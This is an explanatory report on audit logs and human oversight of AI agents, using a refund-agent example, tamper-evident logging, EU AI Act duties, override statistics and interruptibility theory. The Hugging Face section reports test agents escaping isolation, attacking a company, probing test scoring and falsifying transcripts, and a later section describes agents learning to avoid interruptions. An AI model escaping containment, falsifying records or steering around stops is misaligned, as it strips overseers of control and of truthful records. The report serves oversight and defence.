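| When did it take effect? | The gate closing, each worker halting and the last open action settling | The intervention that caused it |
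| What followed? | Corrections, recoveries, messages to customers and restarts | The earlier entry that each one responds to |

Every entry also needs a number in a single sequence, the time, the run's label and the identity of the person or program that acted. If all three refund workers share one account, no one can tell from the log which of them sent a payment. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

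Existing lists of log fields tend to leave out details of human oversight. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in a company's compliance with the AI Act and flags a log that lacks the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity or risk flags. A log could contain all of these and still not show when a stop took effect. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, although many serious failures come from unclear roles or how people exercised oversight.

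Links between entries let the investigator follow one case from beginning to end. For case 88, the main entries are:

| Entry | Time on Monday | Event | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00 | The run starts with the faulty comma setting | The approval for the batch |
| B | 10:00:59 | The agent decides to pay 240 euros | A |
| C | 10:01:00 | The gate releases the payment | B |
| D | 10:01:01 | The payment appears on the supervisor's screen | C |
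| E | 10:01:18 | The supervisor presses stop | A and D |
| F | 10:01:20 | The gate closes and the workers halt | E |
| G | 14:20:00 | Lind corrects the refund to 24 euros | B and C |

Entries E and F are separate because three more cases started between them. Entry D proves only that the payment was on the screen, since the supervisor may have been looking elsewhere.

### Traces for engineers and records for investigators

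Engineers need an operational trace, a detailed record of messages, tool results, timings and errors, to find faults. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends several records of this kind, including a log of every input the model processes and a label that connects a model to the data behind it. Investigators need a much smaller accountability record, which contains the events in the first table above.

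A finished refund produces about six accountability entries: the decision, the payment's release, the payment's outcome, the payment's appearance on the screen, the e-mail's release, and the e-mail's outcome. The stopped run therefore has about 700 entries, which one person could read in a day. Its trace, by contrast, might contain every word of 120 conversations with the model.

Storing the trace and the accountability record separately makes sense because engineers can shorten or sample a trace to save space, but the accountability record has to be complete. The trace also contains more personal data, so the company should delete it sooner and let fewer people read it. An accountability entry can include the hash of the trace it relies on, so that an investigator can check that nobody has changed the trace, if it still exists.

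### How much a decision record can answer

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared two kinds of record. One was a "decision artifact", which lists the options a system considered, the option it chose and why it rejected the others. The other was an admission log, written by a program that receives one proposed action at a time and accepts or rejects it. Chernov asked six questions of each:

1. Did the system admit the request?
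2. Which option served it?
3. What else did the system consider?
4. Why did it reject each rejected alternative?
5. Was an option available that complied with the rules?
6. Can someone work out the decision again from the record and check it?

The decision record contained answers to all six questions, while the admission log contained answers to only the first and fourth. But the test covered only ten decisions, and Chernov wrote the questions, built the system and translated the rules into its format. The rules and correct verdicts did come from a public library for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. The result also follows largely from the design, because an admission program never receives the alternatives and so its log can't list them.

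A record can also get a full score and still be incomplete. An example Chernov publishes answers all six questions but omits the circumstances at the time of the decision and the steps of the chosen plan. None of the questions covers what a person saw, who intervened or what happened afterwards.

The sixth question helps find inconsistencies. In all ten cases, Chernov could reproduce the choice by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules. This check relies on the recorded rankings and rule results, so it can't show that they were correct. If an investigator repeated the refund agent's calculation from its record, she would get 240 euros again, because the record would contain the misread figure.

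### When a complete log does not support a finding

Suppose a bank has two agents. Agent A may read confidential files about a planned takeover, and agent B may send messages to the trading desk. The log lists everything both agents did, and every action was allowed. An investigator wants to know whether confidential information reached the traders. She can't tell from the log unless it records where the contents of B's messages came from.

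Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, uses this example to argue that a log can be complete and unaltered and still not support a legal finding. Janssen argues that to answer yes-or-no questions about particular events, the record must connect the events to the relevant legal categories, such as "confidential source" and "barred recipient". It must also show the relation that decides the answer, which here is whether the message derived from the files.

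Janssen also asks whether a human was able to intervene. To answer this, the investigator needs to know whether someone had authority to stop the run and enough time to use it, which a list of payments doesn't show. Nobody could have intervened in case 88, because the gate released the payment one second after the agent's decision, before the supervisor could see it. By the time the gate released case 117, faulty payments had been on her screen for 17 seconds. If the log also shows that she was on duty and had permission to stop the batch, the investigator can conclude that she could have stopped it by then, but not necessarily that she was slow.

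Janssen claims only that both features are necessary. A record that has them may still be false or incomplete. Janssen plans to test the idea with three panels of experts. One panel will get a plain log, another a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a log with both features. Janssen has no results yet.

The argument seems right, although it is close to the obvious point that nobody can learn from a record what it leaves out. In practice, the company can use it to test the log before deployment. It can write down the findings it may have to make, give the log of a rehearsal to someone who wasn't there, and see which findings that person can establish.

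### What the records of the Hugging Face attack established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had far more material than a refund company would have, but the material was incomplete.

According to OpenAI's technical report, matching records helped connect the agents to the attack. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server. These matches together were much stronger evidence than either company's records alone.

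METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on over 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also inferred that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test scored them than in stealing the answers.

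The data was missing a small part of the agents' activity, and METR had to reconstruct the times of the messages. It couldn't explain why many agents' activity stopped early on 12 July. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, having found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

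Some of OpenAI's conclusions rest on an absence of evidence. For example, the agents had replaced a trusted piece of software with their own version, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it. A missing log entry is strong evidence that no download took place if the log records every download, but it means little if the log records only a sample.

The investigation also found a decision not to stop a run. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an earlier test run whose agents were already using a package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. To judge that advice fairly, an investigator would need to know what the staff had seen when they gave it.

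### Protecting the log step by step

The agent must not be able to write or delete log entries. A separate program should write them, based on what it observes directly. The gate is a good source because every payment request passes through it. If the company instead copied the agent's account of its commands, the log would record falsified commands as real ones.

The log writer has to save each entry to disk before the action goes ahead, as the harness does with intent records. The exception is a stop, where the gate should close first and record the closure afterwards.

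To make later changes detectable, the writer can link the entries in a hash chain:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁* ‖ *eₙ*)

Here *eₙ* is the text of entry *n*, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts. Each hash depends on its entry and on the previous hash, back to an agreed starting value *h₀*. If someone changes 240 euros to 24 in one entry, that entry's hash and all later ones no longer match. But the formula is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute those hashes.

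A digital signature prevents that. The writer signs the latest hash with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. The private key should be on a machine that the log's administrators can't reach. The investigator must also get the public key from somewhere other than the log, since a forger could supply a false log with a matching key. Signatures still don't reveal whether entries are missing from the end of the log. If someone deletes the last 100 entries and their signatures, the remaining signatures are still valid.

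A Merkle tree lets someone check a single entry without reading the rest. The writer hashes every entry in a batch, then hashes the results together in pairs, level by level, until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company provides the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The investigator recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the signed one. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof for one entry in a million needs about 20 hashes, and a proof for one of the 700 entries in the refund run needs 10.

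Finally, the company anchors the log by sending the root to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. After that, anyone who rewrites the anchored entries, even with the private key, will produce a root that doesn't match the auditor's. An insider can still change entries made since the last anchor. A company that anchors once a day would leave the refund run unprotected for hours, so it should also send a root whenever a run stops.

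| Alteration | First step that detects it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits one entry and leaves the others alone | Hash chain |
| Someone without the private key edits an entry and recomputes the later hashes | Signature |
| Someone gives the investigator an altered copy of a single entry | Merkle proof |
| Someone deletes the newest entries | Outside anchor, if it covers them |
| Someone with the private key rewrites the log | Outside anchor, for entries it covers |
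| The company shows two investigators different logs | Outside anchor, if they compare roots |
| An event never reaches the log | None |
| A person enters a false reason | None |

The hashes and signatures cover only the entries the log writer receives, so they cannot detect an event that was never recorded. E-mails that bypass the gate, for example, would be missing from the log even if its hash chain were intact, and only an outside source, such as the e-mail provider's list of sent messages, would reveal them.

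A reviewer may also record a false reason, such as "customer withdrew the claim" when the customer did not. The signature helps to establish that she wrote it and when, but not whether it is true. To check that, the investigator has to compare the reason with the evidence the reviewer saw and perhaps ask the customer.

### What it costs to save every entry

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how much saving records slows a system down. Its prototype checks a request against a rule, writes a record and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record was safely on disk. Someone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, so the company can't quietly delete it.

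The table gives the results for four parallel workers on one Apple computer.

| What happens before the system answers | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| It checks the rule and writes no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| It writes and signs a record, which may still be in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| It saves the record's data to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
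| It saves the data and the file's details to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made each request about 113 times slower than writing the record without waiting. With one worker, a request took about 4 milliseconds. Adding workers didn't increase throughput because the prototype saves one record at a time to keep them in order. It handled about 243 requests a second with one, four or eight workers, and workers waited longer as more were added.

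The refund run is slow enough that waiting for the disk doesn't matter. At 1.5 refunds a second and six entries each, it writes 9 entries a second. Six waits of 4 milliseconds add 24 milliseconds, or about 1%, to a two-second case. With 60 workers, it would write 180 entries a second, which is uncomfortably close to the limit. The company could then save several entries with one disk write, or wait for the disk only when an entry concerns a payment, an e-mail or an intervention.

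The later steps take little time. Beshane's prototype took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a Merkle tree of 100,000 records, and about 4 microseconds to check one proof.

These are one author's measurements of a prototype with a single simple rule, and other disks will give different figures. The prototype also keeps its records on one machine, so a broken disk could still destroy them. Beshane acknowledges that the released software for an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance claims. The new version has a different design and comes with tests for each claim.

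### Legal duties to keep logs

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which probably don't include a refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

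Article 12 gives no list of log fields for most systems, but it does for those that identify people remotely. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, their logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what data matched and who verified the result. Recording who verified the result makes it possible to check whether two people verified a match, as Article 14(5) usually requires.

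Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or signatures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs among its checks for human oversight, but that check comes from a manual for auditors. Janssen finds nothing in Article 12 that requires a log to connect events to legal categories, so a company could comply with the article and still be unable to show that a person could have intervened.

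Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. All these duties start on the same dates as the oversight rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

Six months is a minimum, and it may be too short. A customer might dispute a refund a year later, and tax rules may require the company to keep payment records for much longer. As soon as a run stops because of a suspected fault, the company should also suspend deletion until the investigation is over.

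ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, is at a late stage. National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards catalogue, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German version as a project. European adoption will take longer; iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives a planned date of 14 June 2027.

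European standards bodies are also drafting their own logging standard for the AI Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft went out for comment in May 2026 and hasn't yet been harmonised. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Following either draft before it is harmonised may be good preparation, but it doesn't give a company that presumption.

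### Customers' privacy and staff surveillance

A log with enough detail to answer every question about the refund run also contains customers' names, bank details and complaints. The company can reduce the privacy risk by keeping this material in a separate store and putting only its hash in the log. Beshane's prototype does something similar with prompts.

A plain hash doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess, though. If refunds go up to 1,000 euros, there are only 100,000 possible amounts in cents. Anyone with the log could hash them all in moments and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to join a long random number, called a salt, to the value before hashing it, and to store the salt with the original text.

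A salted hash in the log also lets the company delete a customer's complaint and its salt without breaking the chain that reveals tampering. If the company had written the complaint itself into the chain, deleting it would break every following hash. The investigator can still see that a document existed, when someone used it and that the company has since removed it. An entry for the deletion should give the date, the reason and the person responsible. The company's lawyers will need to assess whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

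Managers can also use the log to monitor staff. Entries showing that faulty payments were on the supervisor's screen for 17 seconds could help clear her of blame, but a manager could use the same kind of entry to time her every day. Supervisors who expect this may click through cases quickly or hesitate to press stop. The company should therefore record what appeared on the screen and what the supervisor decided, but leave out keystrokes, mouse movements and breaks. It should also tell staff what it records and write down the purposes for which anyone may search the log by name.

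Each person's access to the log should depend on their task. Engineers need the trace of the faulty cases, usually without customers' names. Clerks need the payment history of the cases they are correcting. An outside investigator looking into one complaint can receive that case's entries with Merkle proofs, which show that the entries belong to the signed log without exposing other customers' records. Nobody needs edit access, because corrections are added as new entries. The log should also record each time someone reads personal data in it, because a hash check would not detect a clerk looking up a neighbour's refund, which changes no entries.

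## What override records show about the quality of oversight

A manager can use the audit log to count how often people override the agent, but that number doesn't show on its own how good the oversight is. Overrides may be rare because the agent is reliable or because nobody is checking it. If they are frequent, reviewers may be alert, or they may be replacing good decisions with bad ones.

### Two review teams with the same override rate

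The arithmetic is simplest for decisions with only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a refund claim. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

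The term (1 − *e*) × *f* appears in both formulas because each time a reviewer changes a correct decision, it counts as both an override and an error.

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of its decisions, and two teams each review 1,000 of them.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 60% | 10% |
| Share of correct decisions changed (*f*) | 2% | 4.63% |
| Errors corrected | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
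| Correct decisions spoiled | 19 of 950 | 44 of 950 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Final error rate | 3.9% | 8.9% |

Without review, the error rate would be 5%. Team A's reviews lower it and Team B's nearly double it, but a manager who looks only at override rates can't tell the teams apart.

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. For decisions with two options, more than half of overrides must be right. About 61% of Team A's overrides are right, compared with about 10% of Team B's. Checking a sample of overrides would reveal Team B's problem, but it wouldn't show how many errors either team had missed.

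Review can also become harmful when the system improves. Suppose a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases and Team A works exactly as before. Out of 1,000 decisions, the team corrects 6 of the 10 errors but wrongly overturns about 20 correct decisions, raising the error rate from 1% to 2.4%. The override rate falls from 4.9% to 2.6%, which can look like an improvement. With Team A's *d* and *f*, review adds errors whenever *e* is below *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 3.2%.

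The formulas count all errors equally. If a missed error does far more harm than a spoiled decision, review may still be worthwhile at 1%. The formulas also don't quite fit decisions about amounts, because a reviewer can replace one wrong sum with another, which counts as an override but leaves the amount wrong.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A refund clerk makes an omission error by overlooking an overpayment that an AI agent didn't report, and a commission error by refusing an honest claim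 that the agent flagged as fraudulent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links overreliance to complex tasks and time pressure. It also finds that people rely less blindly on a system when they have to answer for their decisions. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people ignore a system after they have seen it make mistakes. In the formulas, automation bias lowers *d* and algorithm aversion raises *f*. A team can have both problems, for example if some members trust the agent too much and others too little.

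*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because that figure is a share of errors, it doesn't show how often the clinicians made them.

Repeated approval requests can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" in which users of its coding agent click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The log would still contain a named person's approval for every action.

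The EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. Bauer points out that a regulator can check whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily verify that the overseer can override a wrong output. Even a log with many overrides wouldn't show whether the overseer can do this, as Team B shows.

### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

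A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how people respond to wrong recommendations in real work. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls a social worker should investigate. Since August 2016, a computer model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the model marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

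For a time, the model showed some wrong scores because it received some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. In a study covering 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did.

Workers sent a call for investigation 66% of the time when it was marked "mandatory", and 57% of the time when that mark was a mistake. They therefore overrode wrong recommendations more often, but still followed most of them.

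Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. The county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still consult the call and the underlying records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. They could not test either explanation. If learning the job first is important, people who have only worked with the tool may be worse at noticing its faults, and a good result in the first year may not last.

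The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so following a miscalculated score was sometimes the right decision. A caller may have described a danger that was missing from the model's data. Even so, this is good evidence that people can catch some errors in real work if they have information that the system lacks or has processed incorrectly.

### Bail judges and their recommendations

The evidence from American bail courts is less encouraging. A bail judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial and on what conditions, often with the help of an algorithm that predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

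How often judges override a recommendation may partly depend on who will take the blame for a bad outcome. In June 2011, Kentucky began to recommend that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Judges could already see the risk levels before then. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased these lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that following a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant commits another crime. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

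Kentucky's median judge still overrode the recommendation for about two-thirds of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The overall override rate also hid a racial inequality. The 2024 version of Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

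Public pressure can change the override rate without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. After the vote, the judges returned to their previous behavior.

The most direct evidence on the quality of overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Their decisions are easier to assess than most because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

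A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released. The data alone therefore show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random within each shift. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some released many more than others. The calculation has three steps:

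1. Compare the judges' release rates with the misconduct rates among the people they released, and extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.
2. Repeat this for groups below different risk scores, to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released only those groups.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a strict judge doesn't look better merely for releasing fewer people.

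An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%. That number is rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would shift it by about six percentage points. Still, the judges seem to have detained people who were, on average, considerably less risky than those they released.

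The 90% figure is fairly robust, since a more cautious method that relied less on extending the trend still gave at least 87%. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a margin of about 28 percentage points either way. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so reviewers with more time might do better. The Review of Economic Studies, a peer-reviewed journal, lists a version of Angelova and colleagues' paper.

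The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, but a judge's override rate did not predict which group they were in. The two groups used different information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant's violent crime, and these extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

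### How often users interrupt a coding agent

Stops are just as hard to interpret as overrides. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users checked fewer actions in advance, letting the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

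Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. The study doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

In the same study, by contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If more interruptions can indicate attentive users and fewer can indicate a better agent, the number of interventions means little until someone checks the agent's work.

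In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories. All the data come from one company's product, so the percentages may not hold for other agents.

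### How to measure what reviewers catch and miss

To find *d*, a company can plant known errors among the real cases. At the refund company, someone could copy old claims, give some of them a wrong decision and send them to reviewers. The gate must block payment on these copies whatever the reviewer decides. The company could measure *f* in the same way, using copies with correct decisions.

Estimating *d* precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. Planted errors also test only the faults somebody thought of, which might not have included the decimal comma. Planting too many will lead reviewers to expect them and be more careful than usual.

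A blind second review can catch errors nobody anticipated. A second person makes a decision from the original claim without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's. The company should sample decisions that reviewers accepted as well as those they changed, because the accepted ones contain the errors reviewers missed.

Suppose Team A has reviewed 10,000 decisions and overridden 490. Second reviewers check 100 of the overrides and find 61 right, so the team corrected an estimated 299 errors. They also check 400 of the 9,510 accepted decisions and find 8 wrong, so the team missed an estimated 190 errors. The team caught roughly 299 of 489 errors, or 61%. Because this estimate relies on only 8 missed errors found in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 80%. Second reviewers make mistakes too, so a third person should look at disagreements that involve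 large sums.

Some decisions can only be judged by what happens later. If a reviewer grants a claim that the agent wanted to refuse, the company can find out whether the goods came back, but if she refuses a claim, the company may never learn whether the customer was honest. Complaints provide some evidence, but many customers with a valid claim will give up without complaining.

For small sums, the company could estimate how often its refusals are wrong by paying a random one in twenty of the claims that reviewers refused and checking how many turn out to be valid. It would sometimes pay a false claim. This experiment is unacceptable where a wrong release could get someone hurt. Assigning cases to reviewers at random is safer and allows the kind of comparison Angelova and colleagues made.

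A stop creates the same gap, since nobody sees what the run would have done next. The refund company can find out because it still has the 80 remaining claims. Engineers can run them against the test payment service with the old setting and count the overpayments the supervisor prevented.

The company should break these results down by reviewer, type of case and version of the agent. An average for the 62 bail judges would have hidden the few who outperformed the algorithm. In Allegheny County, combining calls that had correct scores with calls that had faulty ones would have hidden the workers' ability to tell them apart. But small groups give unreliable results. If the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer with 200 cases sees about 10 errors, and catching 6 rather than 4 may be luck. Comparing reviewers is also unfair if one of them gets all the difficult claims.

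New versions can go through this kind of review before they affect anyone. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* provides for a shadow mode, in which people can evaluate an agent's output before it has real consequences. Clerks could decide claims as usual while the new version's answers go only into the log, where the clerks can't see them.

### Training an agent on people's corrections

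CHAP lists agent evaluation and workflow improvement among the uses of override records. The records can also serve as training data, since each one pairs an agent's answer with a reviewer's correction, but some corrections are worse than the original answers. In the example above, 39% of Team A's corrections and 90% of Team B's would teach the agent a mistake. Accepted decisions are wrong less often, but about 2% of Team A's and 5% of Team B's are errors that reviewers missed.

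In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions using only the information available to the original algorithm. It did better than the weaker judges, probably because it left out their inconsistencies, but worse than the better judges, because they also used relevant facts missing from its data. An agent trained on a skilled reviewer's corrections may likewise fail to learn her skill if the record omits the evidence she used.

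Corrections can also teach the agent to compensate for a fault elsewhere. In case 88, the harness dropped a decimal comma and the agent paid 240 euros instead of 24. If the company trained the agent on the 30 corrections from that batch, the agent might learn to divide such amounts by ten. After engineers repaired the setting, it would then pay the next customer 2.40 euros instead of 24.

Before training, the company should therefore check a correction against the original claim and find out whether the model, the harness or the claim itself caused the error. Reason codes and CHAP's refinement flag can help sort corrections, but they record only what the reviewer believed. The company should then test the retrained agent on verified cases kept out of training and compare results across customer groups. If reviewers have treated some groups less generously, as Albright found with bail, the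 agent may learn to do the same.

### How interruptions can change what an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually chooses the actions that earn more reward more often. An interruption can disturb this process even if nobody intends it as a punishment. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If this happens half the time, the robot may learn to stay inside, although its owner would still prefer it to go out.

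An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. This depends on how the agent learns, and two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect.

Both methods keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, they move the estimate a little towards a target. Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is an action in it, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

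Q-learning target = *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) over all available actions *a′*

Sarsa target = *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that actually came next

Suppose a refund agent earns 10 points for finishing a large refund and 6 for a small one. A supervisor interrupts half of the large refunds and makes the agent hand them to a clerk, which earns the agent nothing. For simplicity, assume that *γ* is 1 and that the agent earns nothing for choosing a case.

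Q-learning values a large refund at 10, because finishing it is the best available action, even if the supervisor sometimes prevents it. Sarsa averages over what actually happened, so it values a large refund at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is less than the 6 for a small refund, which nobody interrupts, so the Sarsa agent learns to prefer small refunds. It would also have a reason to prefer a less visible way of paying large refunds, if one existed.

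Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also show how to repair Sarsa by updating it with an action chosen by the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor forced.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that there are a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. Interruptions may depend on the current situation but not on earlier history. They may become almost certain over time, but only slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. The result describes what the agent learns after unlimited experience, so the agent may behave differently before then.

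The proof applies only if the harness records each interruption in the training data as the forced action, "hand to clerk", instead of the agent's own choice. If the agent chooses "pay", the gate refuses, and the data record "pay" with a reward of 0, even Q-learning will learn that paying large refunds is worth only 5 points.

An agent built on a language model meets few of these conditions. The number of possible conversations is practically unlimited, and the model has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an agent will be indifferent to stops. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that already understands what the stop button does and plans around it.

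It still suggests a sensible way to prepare training data. The company should label every stop and forced action, and neither reward nor penalize the stop itself. An unfinished batch shouldn't count as a failure just because someone halted it. The company also shouldn't leave out stopped runs altogether, because they contain many of the agent's worst errors. In the refund run, it can use the claims to mark the 31 overpayments as wrong, as it would have if nobody had pressed stop.
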